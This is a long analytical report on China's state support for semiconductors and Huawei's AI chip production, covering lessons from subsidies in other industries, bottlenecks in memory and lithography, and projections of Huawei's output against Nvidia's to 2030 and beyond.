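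This rate of 9.2 per cent is less than half the central estimate for logic chips. At this rate, a company needs about 145 times as much experience to halve its costs. Battery makers could increase their experience that much because they started with very little. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, attributes 42 per cent of the fall in battery costs to learning and 34 per cent to technical advances across the industry.

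Battery makers seem to learn in much the same way as chipmakers, with engineers adjusting hundreds of settings to reduce waste. Barwick and colleagues note that Tesla and Panasonic's factory in Nevada at first scrapped 80 to 90 per cent of its output and took years to get this down to 15 per cent. If the factory's running costs stayed the same, each good battery cell would have cost less than a quarter as much by the end.

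From January 2016 to June 2019, China paid its electric-car subsidies only for cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers. Chinese battery makers' share of the home market rose from under 70 per cent to nearly 90 per cent. The two largest, CATL and BYD, gained experience much faster than Panasonic, LG and Samsung. Outside China, the share of electric-car models with Chinese batteries rose from nearly zero in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020.

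The rule moved production from Japanese and South Korean companies to Chinese ones that were less efficient at the time. SCCEI puts the loss to other countries at $7.64 billion. Chinese drivers paid more for their cars, and Chinese carmakers were worse off until local batteries became cheaper. In the economists' model, the policy would have done China more harm than good if it had started five years later, because by then battery makers had already done most of the easy learning.

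The case for subsidy was also stronger in batteries than in shipbuilding, because CATL kept only 22 per cent of the value created by its additional learning. Most of the rest went to carmakers and their customers.

### Why a government might accept the losses

Judged by company profits, the shipbuilding programme was a terrible investment. The economists looked for other benefits and found some evidence for two. More ships meant cheaper freight, which raised China's annual trade by about 5 per cent, or $144 billion, while the subsidies cost $11.3 billion a year. The country gained much less than the value of the extra trade, though, and Kalouptsidi's earlier study estimated that cargo shippers gained only about $400 million in total between 2006 and 2012. The other possible benefit was military. Thirteen state-owned yards that build both warships and commercial ships increased their output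 of both several-fold, although the data are patchy.

Chinese officials may not have been aiming for profit. The government set its shipbuilding targets in tons, and local officials' promotions often depend on output and revenue. If the government judges chipmakers the same way, losses at Huawei's suppliers are weak evidence that it will stop subsidising them.

But a large market share doesn't necessarily bring leverage. Few foreign shipbuilders had closed by 2023, so a buyer that China refused to supply could still order elsewhere. A country that lost access to Chinese solar panels would have fewer alternatives, but the panels it had already installed would keep working.

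Even a modest supply of its own chips would weaken American control, so China doesn't need to win any foreign customers from Nvidia. Commercially, that is much easier than what Chinese solar companies achieved, and the difficulty is mostly technical.

### How well does the comparison fit AI chips?

Bulk carriers are close to a standard product. Their type, size and date of order explain 93 per cent of the variation in price, and it hardly matters which yard built them. Chinese yards could therefore win orders away from Korean yards with a subsidy of less than a fifth of the cost. Solar panels are similar, since buyers mainly compare the price per watt. Huawei can't win orders so easily, because its software is a disadvantage and its chips are much further behind on price than Chinese ships ever were.

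China could afford to close the price gap. To match Nvidia's computing power per dollar, Huawei would have to cut the price of each chip by about $14,000. Subsidising all of Huawei's expected 2026 output by that amount would cost the state around $21 billion, a little under twice what China spent on shipbuilding in an average year. But demand already exceeds supply, so the subsidy wouldn't put any more chips into Chinese data centres.

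Money increased supply in the other industries because companies could buy what they needed to expand. Chinese solar companies started with production lines from Europe, the United States and Japan, and CATL grew out of a battery maker owned by Japan's TDK. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines. Balsinde reports in *Industrial Policy in the Global Economy* that Pinelopi Goldberg, one of the economists behind the estimates of learning in chipmaking, said in a 2025 talk that subsidies for mature industries mostly take business from rivals. She said subsidies for newer industries such as batteries and chips can also promote learning, though in chips they had worked only when companies also had access to the best foreign technology.

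AI chips also improve faster. Solar prices fell by an average of about 15 per cent a year between 2004 and 2019, while Sastry and colleagues' estimate implies that the price of computation falls by 24 to 29 per cent a year. Chinese companies led in solar for much of that period, but in AI chips they are behind Nvidia. A shipyard can still sell bulk carriers after five years without technical progress, but a chip designer in that position would have little to offer anyone who could buy from Nvidia.

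The comparison favours China in two respects. Chipmakers appear to learn faster from experience than battery makers do, and SMIC and CXMT are still at an early stage with the products AI needs, which is when protection is most useful. Huawei's protected home market also resembles the one that the battery rule gave CATL and BYD, but protection harms users more in AI. A driver who pays extra for a Chinese battery still gets a working car, whereas an AI developer that has to use slower chips may end up with a weaker model, which defeats part of the purpose of the protection.

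### Observers have underrated China before

People who expect China to catch up can point out that sceptics were wrong about all three industries. China became the largest shipbuilder in 2009, six years ahead of its premier's target. A 2016 academic article on Chinese solar power was subtitled "why industrial policy failed", yet five years later China made over 80 per cent of the world's solar cells. Solar costs also fell faster than forecasters expected.

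Chinese companies also advanced solar technology, rather than only making cheap versions of foreign panels. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) reports that they held no world records for solar cell efficiency before 2005 and now set almost half of them.

This record is a good reason to distrust any forecast that relies on China running out of patience or on its factories staying inefficient. It is weaker evidence about whether China can do without a machine that nobody will sell it. As with Samsung and BOE, the successes should also be weighed against less famous failures. China has worked on jet engines for decades, but its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with Western engines. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues warn that the success in solar may not carry over to other industries.

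Memory is the part of an AI chip most like a solar panel. Stacking it into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder than making ordinary memory, but it depends heavily on improving yields, as battery makers did. Advanced logic chips are less similar to solar panels and batteries. If China surprises forecasters again, it will probably do so first in memory, which is Huawei's scarcest input.

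## What is China paying for, and what still holds production back?

The Chinese state supports every stage of chipmaking, from design software to the data centres that use the finished chips. The best-known source of this money is a national investment fund, but provinces and cities probably provide most of it. With this support, Chinese companies have built enough foundry capacity to make several times as many AI chips as they do now. They can't finish the additional chips because they are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If they get the memory, SMIC's manufacturing process will be the next constraint.

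### The Big Fund and the provinces

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, mostly buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in a second phase in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024. The three phases total about $100 billion, which is what TSMC would spend on plant and equipment in two and a half years at its 2025 rate. The fund has put $2 billion from its third phase into CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. In June 2026 it became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

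Beijing is also steering long-term investors towards chips, under the slogan "patient capital". The state-owned insurer China Life plans to provide 4.999 billion of the 5 billion yuan in a new chip fund, according to Li (2026), *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*. In June 2026 a group led by CXMT set up a 3.91 billion yuan fund for research that is too slow for ordinary venture capital. A fund linked to Shanghai's government holds 20 per cent of it and the internet company Alibaba about 10 per cent, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. It is hard to say how much of a fund with such mixed ownership counts as state support.

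Provincial spending is harder still to measure. The central government sets goals, and the provinces design and pay for most of the programmes. Goldberg and colleagues found that about two-thirds or more of China's 31 provinces had their own programmes to carry out the chip goals of each five-year plan since 2011. The newsletter ChinaTalk points out that adding up announcements can't give even a rough total, because Chinese governments don't have to publish their spending the way American ones do.

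Goldberg and colleagues therefore relied on press reports of estimates by JW Insights, a Chinese market research firm. Their published ratios imply that China spent about $500 billion on chip policies between 2010 and 2022, more than ten times the $47 billion they count for the Big Fund. They say they don't know how the firm made its estimates or whether these include the Big Fund's investments.

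### Tax breaks, cheap power and guaranteed customers

Since 2020, China has exempted companies that make chips at 28 nanometres or finer from corporate income tax for ten years, if they plan to operate for more than 15. The exemption can't have helped CXMT before 2025, because the company had no profits to tax. State banks also lend to chipmakers at low rates, but chipmakers borrow less than steelmakers or shipyards and raise more of their capital by selling shares.

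Other measures create demand for Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips. On the earlier assumptions about power use, halving the bill would save about $1,400 per Ascend over four years, or 7 per cent of the chip's assumed price. The discount doesn't make up for the Ascend's inefficiency. Matching one B300 takes 6.75 Ascends, whose electricity over the same period would cost about $9,500 even at half price, compared with $2,800 for the B300 at full price.

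Beijing has also told state-funded data centres not to use foreign AI chips, according to a Reuters report from the same month. In December 2025 Reuters reported a less visible rule requiring chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers. This probably makes new plants less productive at first, because many Chinese machines are worse. But it gives Chinese toolmakers the customers and practice they need to improve, much as the battery rule did for CATL and BYD.

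In September 2026 China's government published a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing, and put "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first among its measures for strengthening basic industries. According to *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (People's Daily, 2026), the plan covers design, manufacturing, packaging, equipment, materials and design software, and supports AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Its main numerical target, 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) in annual revenue by 2030, is for the whole electronics industry, including phones and televisions. One analyst quoted in the article named lithography machines, design software and high-end materials as the weak points, and another expected China to overcome them by the end of 2030.

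### Is the support unusually large?

In June 2026 the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a database of the grants, tax concessions and below-market borrowing that 525 large manufacturers received between 2005 and 2024. Chinese chip companies received subsidies worth nearly 10 per cent of their revenue in 2021 and 2022, while the average for chipmakers worldwide from 2005 to 2024 was just over 2 per cent. The gap is narrower when all 15 industries in the database are combined. In 2024, large Chinese companies received subsidies worth 3.1 per cent of their sales, compared with 1.2 per cent in North America and about 0.5 per cent in Europe, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

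The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* finds that support for chipmakers has risen in most regions since 2020, but Chinese companies still receive the most relative to revenue.

Beijing rejected the June report as one-sided, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhu and Guo (2026) give a more detailed rebuttal in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. Both work at CF40, a Chinese think tank, and Guo used to work at China's central bank. Two-thirds of the subsidy that the OECD attributes to Chinese manufacturers is cheap credit. The OECD measures this by assuming that the safest borrowers would normally pay the benchmark lending rate and that riskier ones would pay more. Zhu and Guo reply that banks made 49 per cent of their loans below that rate in March 2026, so it is closer to an average than a minimum.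 If they are right, the OECD overstates the subsidy in cheap loans.

That objection has less force for chips, because chipmakers depend less on loans. The database also leaves out state purchases of shares, the form of support that matters most to chipmakers. Zhu and Guo calculate that government subsidies to SMIC fell from nearly 5 per cent of revenue in 2018 to 2.3 per cent in 2025, though the amount probably grew, because SMIC's sales nearly tripled. But an earlier OECD study, which did count share purchases on generous terms, put SMIC's support at over 40 per cent of revenue, according to TechNode (2019).

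Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's support is large but not exceptional for the size of its market. They differ from the OECD partly because they count different things. Suppose a state bank lends a foundry 10 billion yuan at 2 per cent interest when a private bank would have charged 4 per cent. The OECD counts the 200 million yuan the foundry saves each year, while Goldberg and colleagues count the full 10 billion, because they want to know how much money governments direct towards chips. They also use announced budgets, including money that companies may never receive, whereas the OECD looks for subsidies in company accounts.

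The two estimates also differ because the OECD compares subsidies with company revenue, while Goldberg and colleagues compare them with the size of the whole economy. The revenue of China's chip companies is still small relative to its economy, so the same subsidy looks very large by the OECD's measure and moderate by the other.

Goldberg and colleagues also criticise the earlier OECD study for judging state investments by each company's annual profit. By that measure, Hefei's stake in CXMT was a subsidy in every year that CXMT lost money, even though the stake may now be worth far more than the city paid.

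Their comparison, however, rests on two weak numbers. They calculate that between 2010 and 2022 China spent $42 on chip policies for every $1,000 of average annual GDP, and South Korea spent $51. Nearly all of the Korean figure comes from a single $72 billion package announced in 2021, without which it would be below $5. The Chinese figure depends just as heavily on the provincial estimates, since the Big Fund alone would come to about $4. The $39 billion in the US CHIPS Act comes to about $2 per $1,000 of American GDP. China therefore spends far more than any other large producer except South Korea if the provincial estimates are roughly right, but it may not stand out at all if they are badly inflated.

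Better data may not come soon. The OECD notes that many Chinese companies used to list their government grants one by one but now publish only a single total.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent (figures rounded), which left almost nothing for anyone else. China's main hopes are CXMT and a smaller company, XMC.

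By August 2026, CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's B300, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Two months later, people familiar with the work told Reuters that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. According to their account, summarised in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), CXMT expected to start limited production by the end of the year. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and it will probably cost more than comparable foreign memory.

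If both companies pay the same for a wafer, each usable piece of memory costs CXMT 2.3 to 3.5 times as much. Stacking may explain much of the gap, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, a 25 per cent yield would mean CXMT got each layer right 84 per cent of the time, and a 70 per cent yield would require 96 per cent. At 84 per cent per layer, only about 12 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would work.

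Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies would make enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026 now looks rather high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name, but had not said who made it. CXMT or XMC may be supplying an older type that is easier to make, or some of the memory may be foreign.

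Huawei can't rely on its stockpile of HBM for long, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement of US controls and when they took effect. Most of the stacks hold 16 gigabytes, but the version of the 950DT that Huawei was expected to ship in 2026 needs 24-gigabyte stacks, so the old memory is of little use in the new chip. Smuggled memory can cost several times the normal price. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory became more expensive.

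Money can help a good deal with HBM production. CXMT was due to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, and forecasts used by Epoch AI put the figure at 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected US sanctions. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it could still get the machines for drilling vertical connections from Japanese suppliers, and could use older stacking machines, which are slower but don't add much cost. Practice would help almost as much as new factories, because raising the yield from 25 to 70 per cent would nearly triple the output from the same number of wafers.

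The boom in ordinary memory complicates this, because CXMT gives up an easy profit on every wafer it moves to HBM, where it throws away most of its output. A private company might put off making HBM, but CXMT's state shareholders could press it to go ahead anyway. That may be one of the most useful things they can do for Huawei.

### Lithography

The width of the finest line that a lithography machine can print in one pass is roughly

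k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 at best. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, which gives lines about 43 nanometres wide. Most EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and have an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12.

SMIC gets around this by printing every other line of a layer, then printing the rest in the gaps, and it can repeat the process for finer patterns. Each pass has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. If a design needed 30 extra passes and each one spoiled 1 per cent of the chips, SMIC would lose 26 per cent of them.

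Patel and colleagues note that ASML's older NXT:1980 machines, which Chinese foundries could still buy in 2025, can print 7-nanometre-class chips, though slowly and with low yield. A government can cover the extra cost, but subsidies do much less to increase transistor density. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

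China depends on ASML even for most DUV machines. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a DUV machine made by a Chinese company. In December Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, and the team was struggling to match the precision of Western optics. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

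ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. The Chinese team should be faster because it knows the design works and can hire people who have built such machines. But a machine that makes a few good chips in 2030 would still be some years from running reliably day and night in a factory. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines to matter until after 2030.

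### Foundry capacity

SMIC probably has more than enough wafers for the Ascend chips that Huawei can finish. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or finer in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the illustrative yields used earlier, one wafer gives about 62 working Ascend 950 dies, enough for 31 chips. If a fifth of the packages fail, making 1.5 million chips a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month, or 8 per cent of SMIC's forecast 2026 capacity. Even if the true yield were only a quarter as high, it would take about a third of that capacity.

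SMIC uses most of this capacity for other products, partly because making small phone processors wastes less of each wafer. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could make fewer phones if it wanted more AI chips, and that this would have little effect on China because Xiaomi and Oppo still have their phone chips made in Taiwan.

Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker Huawei created to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues cite reports that Huawei's plants could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. That would be very fast for new factories with little experience, and even with the machines in place, they could still have a low yield of working chips.

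More foundry capacity does little to raise AI chip output while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough HBM, many times the number they expected CXMT's HBM supply to allow.

### Packaging, design software and engineers

Packaging is one of China's strengths. For decades, foreign chip companies have sent chips to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for assembly. JCET and Tongfu are now building capacity to stack memory for CXMT.

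Huawei's packaging is about to get much harder, though. According to Epoch AI, the company plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, which would make the Ascend 970 about four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's denser process can provide little of that gain, so most of it has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If each die or memory stack had a 98 per cent chance of attaching correctly, 89 per cent of packages with two dies and four stacks would work, but only 78 per cent of those with four dies and eight stacks. A failed package also wastes the good memory inside it, so poor packaging makes the memory shortage worse.

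According to figures cited by Goldberg and colleagues, Chinese companies had less than 1 per cent of the market for chip design software, compared with 7 per cent in chip fabrication. Chinese designers mostly use American programs, and the domestic alternatives don't perform as well. Huawei has designed several generations of Ascend chips under sanctions, so design software doesn't appear to limit the number of chips it makes. Software may matter more for stacked chips, which need programs that can plan circuits across several layers and predict where heat will build up.

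China can hire engineers more easily than it can buy machines. CXMT hired people from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and American and Japanese toolmakers taught its staff individual steps of the process. The EUV project reportedly offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan. But few people in the world have raised the yield of an advanced process, and SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's new factories all need them at once. Spreading them across more plants could slow every plant down.

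### Stacking logic dies

Huawei addresses the density problem with LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits between two or more layers of silicon bonded face to face. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre of the package. Signals can also take a short vertical path between layers instead of a long route across the chip, which saves time and power.

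The layers need far more connections than the solder bumps used in HBM can provide. Huawei plans to use hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on one surface directly to those on the other. YMTC already does this with flash memory. Export controls don't cover the bonding machines, most of which come from companies such as EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

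Huawei says its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41 per cent less power and runs 13 per cent faster at its peak. But phone chips are the easy case. Bonding two whole wafers joins the bad dies along with the good ones, and a stack works only if every layer works. The table uses the same illustrative defect density as before and assumes that bonding never fails.

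| Die | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| Largest AI dies, 800 mm² | 12% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones. But placing dies one at a time is slower, and Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on joining whole wafers. Heat is a problem with either method, because some of the heat from one layer has to pass through the other, and an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

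Huawei aims to reach a density equal to a 1.4-nanometre process, or 400 million transistors per square millimetre, by 2031. Two full layers of its 2025 phone chip would reach only about 310 million, so Huawei would need a third layer or denser circuits. Export controls cover some of the machines for making connections through three or more layers.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2028 generation, Feynman, to stack dies too. Those dies would be made on a 1.6-nanometre process and arrive two years before Huawei's first folded Ascend. Stacking could keep Huawei from falling further behind, but it won't put Huawei ahead if Nvidia stacks better dies sooner.

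### From one shortage to the next

The compute a chipmaker can produce is roughly its supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) multiplied by the computing speed it gets from each gigabyte. Epoch AI uses these two factors to break down the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, assuming Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
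| Total compute | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

On these estimates, China closes most of the memory gap in two years, but the total gap only halves because Nvidia's chips improve faster. If CXMT's yields stay near their current level, memory will remain the main problem for longer.

Even with unlimited memory in 2026, Huawei would have been far behind. Patel and colleagues' 5 million 910Cs would equal about 4 million H100s, or a sixth of Nvidia's output. To exceed that, Huawei would have to get more computing speed from each gigabyte of memory by putting more logic in each chip, which would use more of SMIC's wafers. LogicFolding wouldn't reduce the need for wafers, because a chip with two layers of logic needs about twice as much silicon.

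## How soon could the gap close?

Huawei is unlikely to match Nvidia's output before the mid-2030s, and it may never match it. Reaching a tenth of Nvidia's output is more realistic and could happen several years sooner. China may have enough chips for some important purposes while still far behind on output and cost.

### The growth Huawei would need

Suppose the output gap is G, and the follower and the leader grow at steady continuous rates g_F and g_L. Then

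years to parity = ln G / (g_F − g_L).

If Nvidia's output doubles every year, Huawei's would have to grow about 3.8-fold every year to match it in five years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to grow slightly faster than that, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. A continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so doubling every year is a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69. Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's, and ln 26 is 3.26, so Huawei's rate would have to exceed Nvidia's by 3.26 / 5, or 0.65, to reach parity in five years. Huawei's rate, g_F, would therefore have to be about 1.34.

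To reach a tenth of Nvidia's output, Huawei only has to close a gap of 2.6.

| Huawei's goal | Gap to close | Yearly growth needed to get there by 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity with Nvidia | 26-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Half of Nvidia's output | 13-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.6-fold |
| A tenth of Nvidia's output | 2.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.2-fold |

Even the lowest goal would require Huawei's output to grow 2.4-fold a year for five years, or 83-fold in total, because Nvidia's output would rise 32-fold over the same period.

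Huawei is growing much more slowly than that. It is making nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, but the average chip is slower. Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 Ascends in 2025, made up of 653,000 910Cs, each worth about 0.8 of an H100, and older 910Bs. Huawei's compute is growing by a factor of 1.4 in 2026 if a 910B is worth as much as a 910C, and 1.7 if it is worth nothing. If Huawei kept growing at a rate in that range while Nvidia doubled every year, the gap would keep widening.

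Small differences in growth rates greatly change when Huawei would catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei tripled its output every year while Nvidia doubled its own, Huawei would catch up in eight years. If Huawei's output grew 2.5-fold a year instead, it would take nearly 15. Neither company can sustain such rates for long, so the formula is more useful for checking what growth rates a prediction requires than for making one.

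### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. That is hardly more than Huawei's total for 2026, when most of its chips use foreign or slower memory. Huawei would therefore spend two years replacing memory it can no longer get. Nvidia's output is still more than 20 times Huawei's even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Huawei does somewhat better on total memory bandwidth, which rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

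McGuire reaches a similar result for 2027 by assuming chip counts instead of modelling memory. Huawei would produce 1 per cent of Nvidia's compute with 2 million chips and 2 per cent with 4 million.

Smuggling could raise these figures. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

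For 2030 there is only a rough calculation, by Epoch AI. It assumes that by the end of that year Chinese companies will process 2 million wafers a month for ordinary and stacked memory (HBM), well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and that 30 per cent of them will be for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. On these optimistic assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, between half and three-quarters of Nvidia's output in 2026. Epoch AI puts this at 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. If Nvidia's output kept doubling each year until 2030, Huawei would make only 3 to 4.5 per cent as much as Nvidia that year.

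The 2030 figure also depends on the Ascend 980, a chip that had no published specifications when Epoch AI made the estimate. Epoch assumed it would have 384 gigabytes of memory and perform 16 petaFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, which normally implies 8 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers. Huawei has since announced the same amount of memory, with 28 petaFLOPS at 4 bits and 7.2 at 8 bits. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, so the announced specifications would lower the estimate by about a tenth, although the chips would be better at running finished models than Epoch assumed.

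All of these projections assume that memory is the main constraint. If packaging or logic dies run short first, Huawei will make less.

The projections can be extended cautiously beyond 2030. With Chinese HBM alone, the gap falls from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. If it kept halving every two years, Huawei would reach a tenth of Nvidia's output around 2035 and parity around 2041. In the optimistic case, with Nvidia's output still doubling each year, the gap would be about 27-fold in 2030, having halved roughly every year since 2028. At that pace, Huawei would reach a tenth of Nvidia's output around 2031 and parity around 2035. Parity by 2035 would require Huawei's output to grow about fourfold a year for seven years.

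### More bullish forecasts

Morgan Stanley expects China to supply about 70 per cent of its own AI chips by 2030, in a domestic market worth around $91 billion, according to 杨's *大摩重磅报告*. This forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's projections, although those seem far less favourable to China. Seventy per cent of $91 billion is $64 billion, and the bank expects worldwide AI chip sales to reach $753 billion that year, so Chinese chips would have about 8.5 per cent of the world market by value. If a dollar still bought 3.4 times as much computing power from Nvidia, they would provide only about 3 per cent of the world's new compute. The comparison is rough because the bank may define the two markets differently. A country can also become more self-sufficient just by importing fewer chips.

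Charlie Chan, one of the bank's analysts, argues that complete systems matter more than chips, and that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). He may well be right about systems. But if Huawei's software went from three-quarters of the expected performance to all of it, the effective gap would narrow by a factor of only 1.33. A company that triples its output in a year while its rival doubles narrows the gap by a factor of 1.5.

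If Huawei meets its goal of matching the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, it would be only two years behind TSMC, which aims to start making such chips in 2029. Huawei's lag today is much longer. However, the target applies to phone chips, and Huawei plans for density to rise by only about 5 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030 and then by 37 per cent in 2031. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's stacked chips to have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre in 2028, while Huawei is aiming for 400 million in 2031.

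Huawei plans to raise the speed of its best chip from 1 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers in 2026 to 7.2 in 2029, or 1.9-fold a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips has doubled every 1.43 years, or 1.6-fold a year. The average Nvidia chip made in 2026 is about 6.5 times as fast as the average Huawei chip. If both companies kept to these rates, Huawei's chips would match Nvidia's in about 11 years. But Nvidia's chips are currently improving faster than their long-run average, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

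The gap could close in memory bandwidth. Huawei plans a chip with 38.4 terabytes per second for 2029, while Epoch AI's central estimate for Nvidia's best chip of 2028 is 31 terabytes per second. To reach that target, Huawei would need memory that no Chinese company can make yet.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

Nobody outside Huawei knows exactly how many chips it makes, so the best way to check old forecasts is to compare them with newer estimates.

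| Forecast | Made in | Later estimate or event |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department: 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025 | June 2025 | 800,000 from Huawei alone |
| Patel and colleagues: under 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | September 2025 | 1.5 million |
| McGuire: 1 million Huawei chips in 2026, or 2 million in the high case | December 2025 | 1.5 million |
| McGuire: Huawei at under 3 per cent of Nvidia's compute in 2026, or 4 to 5 per cent in the high case | December 2025 | just under 4 per cent |
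| McGuire: no Huawei chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027 | December 2025 | Huawei now plans one for early 2027 |

Forecasters mostly underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. Patel and colleagues, for example, misjudged how long its supply of foreign memory would last and whether it would use slower kinds. But forecasts of Huawei's share of compute have been much more accurate than forecasts of its chip count, partly because the extra chips were slow.

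Predictions about Chinese chipmaking machines have usually been too optimistic. SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, built a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but has not sold it commercially, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). In December 2023 one of its shareholders announced online that SMEE had a 28-nanometre machine, then quickly deleted the post. SMEE still has no such machine ready for production.

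Huawei has therefore tended to beat forecasts when it could use foreign stock or redesign a product around a shortage, while Chinese companies have tended to fall short of forecasts when they had to build a new kind of machine. Projections for the 2030s depend much more on new kinds of machine than those for the next two or three years, which depend mostly on memory and could again prove too low if a company finds a substitute.

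### When could China make its own lithography machines?

Low and colleagues estimate this from ASML's history in two ways. One is to take the date when China began work on a technology and add the number of years the industry took to develop it. The industry started work on commercial EUV in 1997, and TSMC first used it for 5-nanometre production in 2020, 23 years later. If China began in 2015, when it launched its "Made in China 2025" plan, it would reach the same point in 2038, or in 2044 if serious work began only in 2021.

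The other method matches China's newest machine to an older ASML one. Low and colleagues judge the Chinese EUV prototype reported in 2025 to be about as advanced as ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, which came 14 and 12 years before 5-nanometre production. The same delay would put 5-nanometre production on Chinese EUV machines at 2037 to 2039. For deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips, the two methods together give 2032 to 2038.

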